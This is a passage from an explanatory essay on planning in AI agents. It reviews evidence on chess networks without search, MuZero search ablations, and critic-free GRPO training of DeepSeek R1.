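The argument for explicit maximisers is mainly about unfamiliar situations, and ordinary chess positions may not be unfamiliar enough to test it. In Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, the rules are almost the same but the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. One of Ruoss and colleagues' smaller networks was rated 2054 against other programs in ordinary chess but only 1539 in this variant. That 515-point drop is large, though some of it may come from playing different opponents.

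Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this more systematically. They trained a large move-copying network on data that excluded positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece, such as positions with three white queens. They then tested it on those positions and on others even less like its training data.

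| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over much better than its knowledge of which moves are good. The figures probably exaggerate how badly it played, because a player with several extra pieces may have dozens of winning moves, and Stockfish's list contains only ten. The network solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, where each step has a single right answer, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. In full games of Chess960, it was weaker than programs that search, though the gap was smaller against players on Lichess.

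An explicit goal lets a search program work out good moves in new positions, but someone has to change the goal when the game requires a different one. In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its goal for Black is to checkmate White's king, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a modified version.

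### Predicting the game without a tree

A network can look ahead when it plays even if no program searches a tree of moves. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess network that learned to predict the future of the game and uses this prediction to choose its move. The network uses diffusion, starting with a meaningless draft and refining it over several passes. It was 19.2% better at choosing the right move than a network that answers in one step, as Ruoss and colleagues' networks do, and 14% better than a network combined with tree search.

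This suggests that predicting the future is useful in chess, whether or not the agent explores a tree. It also shows that "without search" is ambiguous. This network predicts how the game will continue before it moves, so it meets at least part of the functional definition of planning, whereas a network that only reacts meets none of it. The network beat one version of tree search, but that does not mean it would beat the strongest chess programs.

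### Removing search from MuZero

Stockfish's search took place before Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks, but an agent can also learn from its own searches. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) compare decision-time planning, in which an agent plans when it acts, with background planning, in which it improves its stored value estimates using experience simulated by its model. They found that background planning did better in the older, simpler versions of both methods, but that decision-time planning did as well or better in modern versions, including when agents moved to new tasks. One reason they give is that decision-time planning can improve on the policy the agent learned in training.

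MuZero combines learning with search through a learned model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the searches give MuZero better targets to learn from, and that what it learns improves its later searches.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed these uses separately to find out which matters most. They used eight tasks: Sokoban, Go on a small board, three video games in which the player moves through mazes or dangers, and three simulations in which a body has to run, stand or swing upright. In the most reduced version, MuZero looked only one step ahead to produce its learning targets and chose actions without searching. The other versions restored deeper search for learning, for choosing actions during training, or for both.

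| Deeper search for learning targets | Search to act during training | Search to act after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 46.7% |
| yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

A score of 0% matches an untrained network, and 100% matches the complete MuZero. An agent that searched throughout training but not afterwards kept about nine-tenths of its performance. Search during training has two separate benefits. It shows the agent which actions were better, and it leads the agent to situations that are more useful to learn from.

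Search after training mattered mainly in Go and in Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing upright. It helped little in the other six tasks, including Sokoban. Deep search was often unnecessary even during training. Agents that looked only two steps ahead while training did reasonably well in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments don't require much sophisticated reasoning.

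They also gave trained agents a simulator that predicted every result exactly, and replaced the usual tree search with one that tries every action in turn. Performance collapsed, and in Sokoban this method did much worse than following the learned policy without search. The value estimates were at fault, and were apparently least reliable for actions the agent rarely took. The usual search avoids most of those actions because the policy guides it towards familiar ones.

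Suppose the familiar action is worth 0.6 and the agent estimates this correctly. Four other actions are worth only 0.2, but the agent has a one-in-four chance of overestimating each at 0.9. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will then choose badly about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), although most of its estimates are right. Searching harder makes this worse, because it gives the agent more chances to find an option it has overrated. Heuristics that limit which options the agent considers can make these bad choices less frequent.

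Search did little to help MuZero in new environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and then tested them on others. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly, and too much search lowered them. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, particularly for agents that had trained on few mazes, but they still scored far below an agent trained on the new mazes.

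### Training without a value network

All these versions of MuZero kept their value estimates, so comparing them can't show whether an agent needs any. Some recent language models provide a better test. Developers usually trained such models with rewards using an actor-critic method, in which a second network, the critic, estimates value. The critic is often about as large as the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with group relative policy optimisation, which doesn't use a critic.

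The model writes several answers to the same question, and each receives a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes every step of the right answers more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely, much as the policy-gradient rule does for the rat with two levers.

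The average of 0.25 is an estimate of how likely the model is to solve the problem. But the method calculates it from answers the model has already written and discards it after one update. The method never estimates how promising a half-finished solution is, although a solution can run to thousands of words before the model receives any reward. This is good evidence that long-term optimisation doesn't require a learned value estimator, even during training.

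A value network would still have advantages. If its estimate of success fell from 0.5 to 0.2 after a certain step, training could discourage that step. The group method rewards every step of a right answer equally, including mistakes the model later corrected. The group method also needs the model to succeed sometimes. If a model solved a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight attempts would contain a right answer, and the model would learn nothing from the rest. R1 could learn this way because it had already learned a great deal from human writing.

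Even without a value network, the trained model may have learned other ways to evaluate its progress. For example, a reasoning model can write that an approach isn't working and try another, which involves judging a half-finished solution without assigning it a number.

### What each comparison isolates

Ruoss and colleagues' networks play well without searching during the game, but every estimate they learned came from Stockfish's searches. Their success therefore doesn't show that training could have produced such good players without any search. The experiments on MuZero address this more directly, because the version with the least search learned much less than the others.

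The evidence on value estimates is less clear. Networks that copied moves played worse than those that learned values, but they also learned less from each example. A better-controlled test would train two networks on Stockfish's assessment of every move, have one compare values and the other choose a move directly, and then test both on unfamiliar positions. R1 shows that its kind of training doesn't require a value network, but not how much better or worse the model would have been with one.

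Search barely helped MuZero in new mazes, although it might be expected to matter most on new tasks. This is probably because MuZero's search relied on a policy and value estimates learned in the old mazes, which were unreliable in the new ones even when the simulator was exact. An agent that derives its actions from its goals still has to judge where those actions lead and how good the results are. If it learned to make those judgements in familiar situations, they can fail in unfamiliar ones, just as heuristics do.
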